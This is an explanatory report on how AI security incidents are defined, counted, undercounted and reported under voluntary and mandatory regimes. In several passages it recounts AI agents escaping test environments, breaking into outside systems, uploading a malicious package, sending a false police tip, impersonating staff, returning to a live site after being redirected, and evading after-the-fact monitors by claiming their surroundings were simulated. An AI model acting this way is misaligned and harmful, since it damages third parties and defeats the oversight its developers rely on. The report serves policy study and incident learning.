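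Leaving "incident" undefined is worse than defining it imperfectly. In October, the White House task force told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, doesn't define an incident. With tens of thousands of episodes under review, a company could reasonably wonder whether to send the government a few notices or several thousand.

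A single definition works poorly because its users have different purposes. An emergency authority needs a few urgent reports about disasters. A researcher looking for early signs of such disasters needs reports of near-misses, which are much more numerous and would overwhelm the authority. A definition that suited one would be nearly useless to the other. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, for example, would exclude the visa applications, though a developer would want to learn from them.

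It would probably be better to apply several linked definitions to a shared set of records. Each record would describe one event and list the definitions it met and the number of victims and runs. A regulator could then select the serious incidents, and a developer could select the near-misses. Ordinary breach reports already do something similar. Every breach in Verizon's data is also an incident, and readers can choose which to count.

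The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes for classifying its cases, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Using several schemes takes more work, and the extra labels may remain unfinished. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

Records of the same incident are hard to link when different organisations each know only part of what happened. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July. If each company had sent a report to a database, its maintainers would have needed to recognise that both reports described the same attack, merge them, and change the source from an unknown intruder to an AI system.

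## How many AI incidents go unrecorded, and why?

The Hugging Face attack left records at two companies. Other AI incidents leave a record at one company or none, and most public collections include them only if a journalist reports them. A low count can therefore mean that few incidents happened or that few people heard about them. Nobody yet knows how large the gap is between the incidents that happen and those that are counted, but there is good evidence of where it arises.

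### How cases enter the collections

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to send in news articles, court filings and social media posts, and its editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues report that the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors pass on articles they come across rather than searching for incidents.

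The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software instead of volunteers. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models label each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. The monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, up from 14,530 around the middle of the year.

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, also takes submissions, but mostly about flaws in AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's website. One report describes a model that gave biased readings of a neutral sentence about the country where a film was made. The bias is a fault, but nobody attacked the model or used it in an attack.

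For *The Agent Incident Registry*, which covers AI agents and similar systems up to September 2026, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' blogs and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needs a retrievable source and a quotation from it, so they set aside 52 leads that had no such source. Only 184 of the 487 records involve real harm to somebody. Most of the others describe a flaw or demonstrate what an attacker could do.

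MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, runs a confidential scheme in which organisations submit AI incidents and MITRE shares anonymised versions with a trusted group of contributors. Confidentiality may lead organisations to report cases that journalists would never hear about, but outsiders can't examine the reports.

| Collection | How a case gets in | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
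| AI Incident Database | Volunteers submit reports and editors check them | Entries numbered up to 1618 by the end of July |
| OECD monitor | Software groups and labels news stories | About 18,935 incidents and hazards |
| AVID | Contributors submit flaws | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports |
| Agent Incident Registry | Researchers search 17 kinds of source | 487 records |
| MITRE's sharing scheme | Organisations submit cases in confidence | Records not public |

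News coverage favours sudden, dramatic events that obviously involve AI and have an English-speaking victim who is willing to talk. A robotaxi that drives into floodwater makes the news, but a small accountancy firm whose AI assistant sends three clients' tax returns to the wrong people probably doesn't. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and that the editor placed only 11 of them in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

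At least 15 of the same 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, then searched the local press for earlier cases. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Atherton had searched other Balkan news sources in the same way for the previous quarter, which had 109 new entries. So the rise from 109 to 148 partly reflects which news sources one editor searched.

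### How the losses multiply

Before an incident appears in a public collection, somebody must notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it. The people who run the collection must then find it and accept it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases at these stages multiply.

Suppose incidents must pass through five stages to be recorded, and 60% of those that reach each stage get through. Then about 8% of all incidents (0.6⁵) reach the collection. If better monitoring raised the first stage's rate from 60% to 90%, the collection would grow by half with no increase in actual incidents. AI companies are improving their monitoring quickly, so some growth of this kind is likely.

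### Incidents that nobody notices

The best-documented undetected incidents come from Anthropic's review of its own past tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching about 141,000 test runs on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and by 24 July it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

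When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic and its testing partner hadn't known that the test machines were online. Without OpenAI's announcement, the search might have started much later.

The search also missed a break-in from January. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, but that doesn't prove there were none. A search that catches 80% of such cases would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of catching all four known ones, and could still miss another.

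Automated monitoring also misses incidents. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the break-ins. Those that block actions as they happen did so reliably, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led these monitors to rule out real harm.

Commercial AI services also depend heavily on people to notice problems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of incidents at generative AI services, compared with 13.7% at other cloud services. Automated monitors detected the rest. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Monitors can easily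 detect when a service stops responding, but nonsensical answers are much harder for them to detect and are often reported by users.

These were operational faults, not breaches, so the 38.3% doesn't measure how many attacks go unnoticed. It also covers only incidents that somebody eventually reported. A stolen customer list gives users much less reason to complain than a nonsensical answer does, so people may be a less reliable backup for detecting security incidents.

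### Incidents that nobody connects with AI

A victim can notice an event without realising that AI caused it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police through a public web form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

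The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic discovered what had happened on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anyone who opened the spam folder in July would have found a vague message from someone who recalled seeing a person near the scene. It looked much like a false tip from a human, and only Anthropic had the records to show that a model wrote it.

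In a similar case, during one of Anthropic's break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The package presumably looked to PyPI like those that human criminals upload. If PyPI had reported it to a breach database, the entry would probably have listed an unknown outsider as the actor.

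Victims are often unsure whether they have been attacked. In IBM's 2025 survey, 8% of organisations didn't know whether anyone had attacked their AI. That figure may understate the problem, because some organisations that answered "no" may have meant only that they had found no sign of an attack.

### Observations that never become useful records

Even when employees see something wrong, their employer may not treat it as an incident. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that one of its teams had seen agents communicating without permission in late May 2026. Nobody escalated this as significant, and the agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A system for collecting near-miss reports might have prompted someone to ask what the messages were for. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries routinely collect such reports, and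 that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

The evidence may also be spread across several organisations. Suppose a hotel chain's booking assistant runs on a developer's model, through a cloud provider, with software from a small supplier. The supplier might see a failed login, the developer an odd request and the hotel an angry guest. None would have enough evidence alone to identify an attack. Complete logs would help, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that logs of users' conversations raise privacy concerns, and that current memory systems for agents may not preserve enough detail for an investigation.

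Early records can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described Claude's three break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's values, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after finding that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was a simulation. It regretted basing such strong claims on what Claude had written. The September account adds that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, whereas the July account described only access to the data. An analyst who coded the case in July would have recorded a loss of confidentiality and missed the damage to integrity and availability.

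Outsiders who find a problem may have nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no channel for reporting security flaws at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Even policies that covered AI rarely accepted reports of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). These channels are for reporting flaws rather than incidents, but a researcher who finds a flaw may also be the first to notice that attackers are using it.

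### What companies tell investors

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of company disclosure, compares known AI incidents with what companies told the SEC. It combined three public databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, and identified 9,001 incidents since 2016. It also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI involved. US rules require these companies to describe their material risks.

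The researchers used two AI models to sort both the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, such as security vulnerabilities and discrimination. On a sample of 100 incidents, a person's labels agreed closely with the main model's. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could then check whether the company had disclosed the relevant type of risk before the incident and in its next filing.

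| | Risk disclosed before the incident | Risk not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company didn't disclose either before or after the incident. Even when a company had warned of a risk, it usually left the warning unchanged after an incident or revised it only in general terms. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks but didn't acknowledge that they had already led to an incident.

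Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, a group that includes attacks on AI, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies that only used someone else's AI had warned of the risk in advance for 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only supplied the AI. This difference is worrying for anyone trying to count security incidents, because far more companies use AI than make it.

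The 1.7% shows how poorly securities filings work as a record of AI incidents, but it doesn't mean that companies hide the other 98%. Every incident in the study was already public, usually because of news coverage, and some companies may have acknowledged theirs in a blog post or an interview. A misleading image in Google's search results may also be too minor for Alphabet's shareholders to care about. The study can't show how many incidents never became public.

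The matching method also favors companies, because it counts even a vague warning as disclosure. However, 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI had more incidents in the databases than any registered company except Alphabet, but the study excludes it because it was privately owned.

### Reasons to stay silent

A company that discloses an incident bears most of the cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose disclosure would cost a software firm $2 million in legal fees and lost customers, and concealment would cost it $10 million if somebody found out. If the chance of discovery is 5%, concealment has an expected cost of $500,000, so it looks cheaper. Disclosure becomes cheaper only if that chance exceeds 20%. Other firms could use the information to prevent the same attack, but their savings aren't part of this calculation.

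Legal liability is a major risk of disclosing an incident. ABC News reports that the Hugging Face attack led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. A public account of what went wrong can give claimants evidence they would otherwise struggle to obtain. Disclosure can also harm a company's reputation. The Philadelphia police publicly criticised Anthropic over an incident that the company had itself reported to them.

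Lawyers may also limit what investigators write down. American law often protects lawyers' communications with their clients, and documents prepared for a court case, from disclosure to the other side. After a breach, a company's lawyers therefore often hire the forensic firm themselves, hoping this protection will cover its report. Courts don't always agree that it does. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to give Mandiant's forensic report on its 2019 breach to customers who were suing the bank. A cautious lawyer could reasonably respond by asking for a shorter report, or none, and by refusing to share any report with researchers.

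Confidentiality restricts disclosure even when a developer wants to publish. In October, Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations its models had affected, partly because they asked it to, and so gave less detail about each case. It also wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which is a good reason to stay silent until the owners have fixed them. For METR's investigation of the four break-ins, Anthropic had to agree to let its employees share confidential information, and most researchers have no such agreement.

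Some pressures also encourage companies to find and report incidents. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and it urged other developers to search their own records. Once several companies have published their incidents, customers may become suspicious of a company that reports none.

Ordinary cybercrime gives an idea of how many incidents these incentives can keep unreported. In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the computer systems of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see whom it had attacked. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported a problem to law enforcement. Ransomware victims almost always notice the attack, so most of those who didn't report it probably chose not to. Many AI incidents, by contrast, could go unreported because nobody notices them. The 20% figure covers only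 one gang's victims, so multiplying the number of known AI incidents by five to estimate the total would be a guess.

### Estimating the hidden total

The FBI could compare police reports with the gang's own records. When no complete list exists, researchers can sometimes estimate the total from two incomplete ones. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

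Incident lists can take the place of the two catches. Suppose one database has 400 AI incidents, another has 250, and 50 appear in both. The first database contains 50 of the second one's 250 cases, or 20%. If it contains 20% of all incidents too, the total is 400 ÷ 0.2, or 2,000. In general,

estimated total = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) ÷ number on both lists

The two databases together contain 600 different incidents (400 + 250 − 50), so about 1,400 of an estimated 2,000 are missing from both. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes this estimate uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 1,500 to 2,400.

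The most important assumption is that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Databases that rely on the same news stories violate this assumption. Suppose there are 2,000 incidents, but journalists cover only 500 of them. Each database draws its cases at random from those 500, and again one finds 400 and the other 250. About 200 cases will appear in both (400 × 250 ÷ 500), so the formula gives a total of 500. That is the correct number of incidents that made the news, but it leaves out the other 1,500.

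Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the databases describe the same incident so differently that a researcher fails to match the records, the overlap looks smaller than it is. Missing half of the 50 matches in the first example would double the estimate to 4,000. Such misses could easily happen with AI incidents, because a victim may report an unknown hacker while the developer reports a misbehaving agent. The estimate is also too high when the databases specialise in different kinds of incident, because few incidents appear in both.

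Kumar and colleagues merged 115 of their 602 candidates into other records as duplicates. They warn that these duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events went undisclosed, because their sources overlap and they didn't sample them at random. Anthropic's two searches have the same problem. The first found three break-ins and the second found four, including the same three, so the formula gives a total of four (3 × 4 ÷ 3). But Anthropic designed the second search after studying what the first had missed, and both searches would have missed a break-in that left no trace in the transcripts.

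Better estimates would need lists that record incidents through different channels, such as developers' logs and victims' insurance claims. With three or more lists, statisticians can test for some kinds of dependence between them and adjust for it. No method can estimate the number of incidents that have no chance of appearing on any list.

### When a collection counts too much

A collection can miss most incidents and still contain duplicates or entries that don't describe a single incident. The OECD's monitor groups articles published within a rolling four-day window, so a story that reporters return to weeks later can be recorded as a second incident. One OECD entry is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic disclosed the break-ins that the entry describes. Mengesha and colleagues also found entries that describe general trends or combine many events.

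The monitor's hazard category is very broad. On 10 November 2026 the OECD added entries about Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components and about a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs. The software-generated justification for each was that it could plausibly lead to harm. Neither is a security incident, though both may interest policymakers.

Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether harm had occurred and whether AI had contributed to it, then merged duplicates. This left 6,129 incidents from the monitor, which had labelled 9,218 entries as incidents by mid-2026. Some of the difference is real incidents that the researchers credited to another database, so it doesn't measure the monitor's error rate.

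Weak allegations are harder to remove. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm, and many of its titles contain the words "reportedly" or "purportedly". A grandmother who loses her savings to a caller who sounds like her grandson may believe that a criminal cloned his voice, when the caller was a good mimic on a bad line. Rejecting every such case would exclude many real victims of voice cloning who have no recording to analyse, but accepting them all attributes some ordinary fraud to AI.

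Mengesha and colleagues argue that underreporting is so widespread that even a database with some overcounting gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. That is probably right for AI incidents as a whole, but less so for narrow categories. Suppose a database has 50 entries on voice-cloning scams, of which 30 are genuine and 20 are duplicates or mistakes. The count of 50 is a safe minimum if 100 such scams happened, but it is too high if only 40 did, even though the database would be missing a quarter of them.

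## Should reporting AI incidents be voluntary or mandatory?

A company that expects disclosure to hurt it more than silence may still report an incident if the law requires it. Several laws require AI companies to report incidents, but most apply only after serious harm. The Hugging Face attack led to a formal report in Europe, though lawyers disagree about whether it was compulsory. The most detailed accounts of AI incidents have come from companies that chose to publish them.

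### The duties in December 2026

The table lists the reporting duties most relevant to AI security incidents. OES is California's Office of Emergency Services, and CIRCIA is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authority | Nothing routinely |
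| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office | Nothing routinely |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | OES, or an emergency authority for the 24-hour notice | Anonymised annual report from 2027 |
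| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Annual report |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Larger organisations in critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | CISA | Anonymised summaries |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Public companies | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding it is material | SEC | The filing itself |

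Article 73 covers systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the deadline starts once the provider knows of the incident and has established a link to its AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A provider that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

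Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, as in the original act. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply, so providers need to check the current date for their own product.

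Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The legal duty to report took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine developers for neglecting it until August 2026.

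California's law covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), a report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that both set a shorter deadline than California's, at 72 hours, but define an incident in essentially the same way.

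CIRCIA was enacted in 2022, but its deadlines don't apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. The table gives the proposed terms, so a company should check the rule's current status before relying on them.

### Which duties did the Hugging Face attack trigger?

| Rule | Did the attack trigger it? | Who would have reported |
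|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No, because the agents were in an internal test and were not a high-risk product | Nobody |
| Article 55 | Disputed | OpenAI, which did report |
| SB 53 | No, according to California officials | OpenAI |
| RAISE Act | Not in force, and its definition is the same as California's | OpenAI |
| CIRCIA | Possibly, if a final rule had been in force | Hugging Face, and perhaps OpenAI |
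| Form 8-K | No, because both companies were privately owned | Nobody |

Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested it against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. They thought the hardest condition to meet in the definition's deception clause was a material increase in catastrophic risk. They also found the clause circular, because a developer has to report only if an agent deceived someone, but usually has to investigate to establish that. California officials later said that the attack fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

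In Europe, the attack led to one formal report under the EU AI Act, which OpenAI made to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful that it was reportable, because it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began investigating.

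The SEC's rule, Item 1.05, has a different gap because it covers only incidents that endanger a company's own systems or the information on them. The rule has applied to Anthropic since it became a public company in November 2026. But if Claude broke into another firm's database and left Anthropic's systems unharmed, Anthropic might not have to file a report, even if the resulting lawsuits were expensive.

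Laws that make reporting depend on harm also treat identical behaviour differently depending on luck. Suppose the escaped agents had broken into a hospital instead of an AI platform, and a patient had died because doctors couldn't open a medical record. That could have counted as a loss of control causing death, which California requires developers to report. The agents' behaviour and the failed safeguards would have been the same, and an engineer trying to prevent the next escape could learn as much from either incident.

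### California's first annual report

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires OES to produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report, and to send it to the legislature and the governor. The report must leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

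Developers have to supply little information, so the report might contain only the number of incidents, how many fell under each of the law's four kinds, when they happened, and how many involved a developer's internal use of a model. It might also include incidents reported by members of the public, which OES may review but doesn't have to. Developers don't have to say how many models or agents they were running, so the state couldn't calculate an incident rate from their reports.

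The first edition could include very few incidents. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' definition. A count of zero for 2026 would be accurate under the statute, but readers who don't know the definition could think California's AI companies had few incidents of any kind. OES could prevent this by printing the definition next to the count and saying which well-known events fell outside it.

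Keeping companies anonymous will be difficult too, because only a handful train models large enough for SB 53 to apply. If the report mentioned a model deceiving its developer during internal testing in July, many readers could probably guess which company it was. OES may have to leave out the details that would make a case useful.

The state's attorney general must produce a second annual anonymised report, on disclosures by AI companies' employees. It could reveal problems that employers didn't consider reportable. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It lists how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

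### Requests without legal force

Companies have no clear federal duty to report AI incidents. Voluntary October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA asks them to notify the government and the public, coordinate with affected parties, and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision.

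California could make federal guidance binding on developers that choose to follow it. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but violating it would break California law.

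The White House task force said companies "must immediately disclose" incidents, but its statement is neither a statute nor a regulation. Almost two months later, Fischer and Presta found that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. A company that ignored the task force's demand might damage its relations with the government, which is also a customer. Congress could create a legal duty to report, and the proposed FRONTIER Act includes serious-incident reporting, according to RadarFirst's *FRONTIER Act AI Incident Management*.

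Developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have also agreed to share information with one another about unauthorised access to their models, flaws that could compromise AI safety or security, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement but finds the details of its use unclear. Members may be learning a lot from the exchange, but outsiders can't use it to count incidents because it is private.

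Companies' record of voluntary disclosure is mixed. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government after discovering that one of its agents had breached a government portal for Medicare statistics, and it sent the notice to a general public inbox. It later apologised for waiting until its internal investigation was finished. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

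Two small organisations did much better. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to break into the database and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, the agents realised it was a copy and twice found their way back to the real one.

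Both organisations published accounts on the same day. Trajectory's disclosed an embarrassing gap in its oversight that arose when a manager went on medical leave. No statutory form calls for that kind of detail, and it may be the most useful fact in the account. Neely argues that the certainty that the other would publish disciplined each organisation, but acknowledges that two reports are weak evidence for a general conclusion. A company that is the only one to know about an incident does not face this pressure.

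### How aviation persuades pilots to report themselves

The best-known voluntary system for reporting near-misses is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

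The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports. The system works like this:

1. A pilot who has, say, drifted into the wrong airspace sends NASA an account of what happened. Controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report as well.
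2. NASA's analysts check whether the account describes an accident or a crime. They pass those cases to the authorities with the names attached, because confidentiality doesn't cover them.
3. For other cases, the analysts can telephone the pilot to ask what the form left out, such as how tired the crew were.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot, stamped with the date, and removes names and other identifying details from its own record.
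5. NASA warns airlines and the FAA about urgent hazards and adds the anonymous account to a public database.

The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish pilots. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days and the FAA had found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The stamped slip is the pilot's proof of having reported.

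The immunity is limited, but it gives pilots a personal reason to report. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, though it warns that they can't show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. The reports only establish the minimum number of times it occurred.

### What carries over to AI

Keeping the people who collect reports separate from those who punish is the easiest part to copy. The US government is currently doing something closer to the opposite. Anthropic itself told the government that its model had submitted visa applications to the State Department, and the White House task force then publicly condemned the company's incidents. The official designing the reporting process works for a department that buys AI. A company would probably be more candid about near-misses with a body that neither buys its products nor issues statements about the company.

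Removing names is much less effective at hiding the source of an AI incident report than the source of a pilot's report. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and almost any of them could have reported a missed altitude, but very few companies could have reported several hundred agents attacking an AI platform. Removing enough detail to hide the company would also remove most of what another engineer needs to know.

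Immunity is harder to offer to AI companies than to pilots because more people can take action against them. The FAA can waive its own penalties, which are a pilot's main worry. An AI company also has to worry about customers, victims and 50 state attorneys general. *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey, 2026) reports that 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its disclosure about Hugging Face, saying it may have broken state and federal law. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later in August, and California's did so in September. No federal agency can waive those cases unless Congress gives it the power.

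Pilots also value immunity because radar or a controller may well have recorded their mistake. AI developers often hold the only evidence of an incident, so a promise to waive a fine gives them little reason to report it. Reporting could also expose them to expensive lawsuits. Immunity would be a stronger incentive if outside auditors or affected companies were more likely to notice incidents.

An AI version might work better if it took reports from individuals. An engineer who saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages could report it without naming the employer. Readers might still guess the company, but they usually couldn't identify the engineer, because frontier developers, testing firms and cloud companies employ many thousands of people. The immunity would protect the engineer's job, much as SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

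### What breach-notification laws achieved

The closest precedents for compulsory reporting are the state laws that require organisations to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. California's was the first to take effect, in 2003. Other states followed at different times, so researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that had just adopted a law and states that hadn't.

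In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009 to estimate that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, put the effect at just under 2%. The complaints are an imperfect measure because a notification letter may lead people to notice and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. If so, the laws prevented more identity theft than the complaints suggest.

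*More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) found that data breach notification laws slightly reduced identity theft between 2005 and 2017. It also concluded that the wider security community can learn from the notifications when attorneys general publish them.

The small benefit consumers get from breach notification laws doesn't transfer directly to AI incident reporting. Breach laws work partly because the people who receive the letters can act on them, for example by freezing their credit. Most AI incident reports go to an official, who has to act on them before anyone else benefits. Breach laws can't substitute for AI incident reporting either, because most of the rogue agent attacks reported so far did not expose personal data, according to Fischer and Presta.

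The laws have had a more encouraging effect on the evidence. Before they existed, companies could keep most breaches secret. Compulsory notices gave researchers lists of breaches that didn't depend on journalists, including the health department's count of large breaches. The lists are incomplete, but every organisation the law covers must report under the same known legal threshold, and nobody has a comparable list of AI incidents.

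### Wider coverage or fuller reports?

Suppose ten developers have 1,000 incidents and near-misses in a year, of which 20 meet a legal definition of "serious". If developers report 80% of those 20, a mandate produces 16 brief reports, spread across the industry. A voluntary scheme might collect 100 long reports, 90 of them from two unusually open developers. The mandatory reports give a reasonable minimum for the number of serious incidents. Engineers can learn how safeguards fail from the voluntary reports, but these are poor evidence about the other eight developers.

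A mandate also protects companies that are open about their incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. If every developer has to report, filing a report no longer suggests that a company has unusual problems.

The main objection to mandatory reporting is that companies can comply with the law while disclosing very little. Under SB 53, a lawyer could describe an attack by hundreds of agents in a few sentences, saying that an internal model reached an outside network during testing and that the company has contained it. Arnold and Llerena list questions such a report would leave open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how the developer noticed the attack, and whether there had been earlier warnings. They recommend giving agencies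 the power to set more detailed requirements and to investigate.

Badly designed duties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. All the AI laws start their deadlines when the developer discovers or becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip that its model sent to Philadelphia's police, and a 72-hour deadline wouldn't have started until then. A developer with poor monitoring would have fewer incidents to report than a careful competitor, without missing any deadline. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a minimum standard of monitoring.

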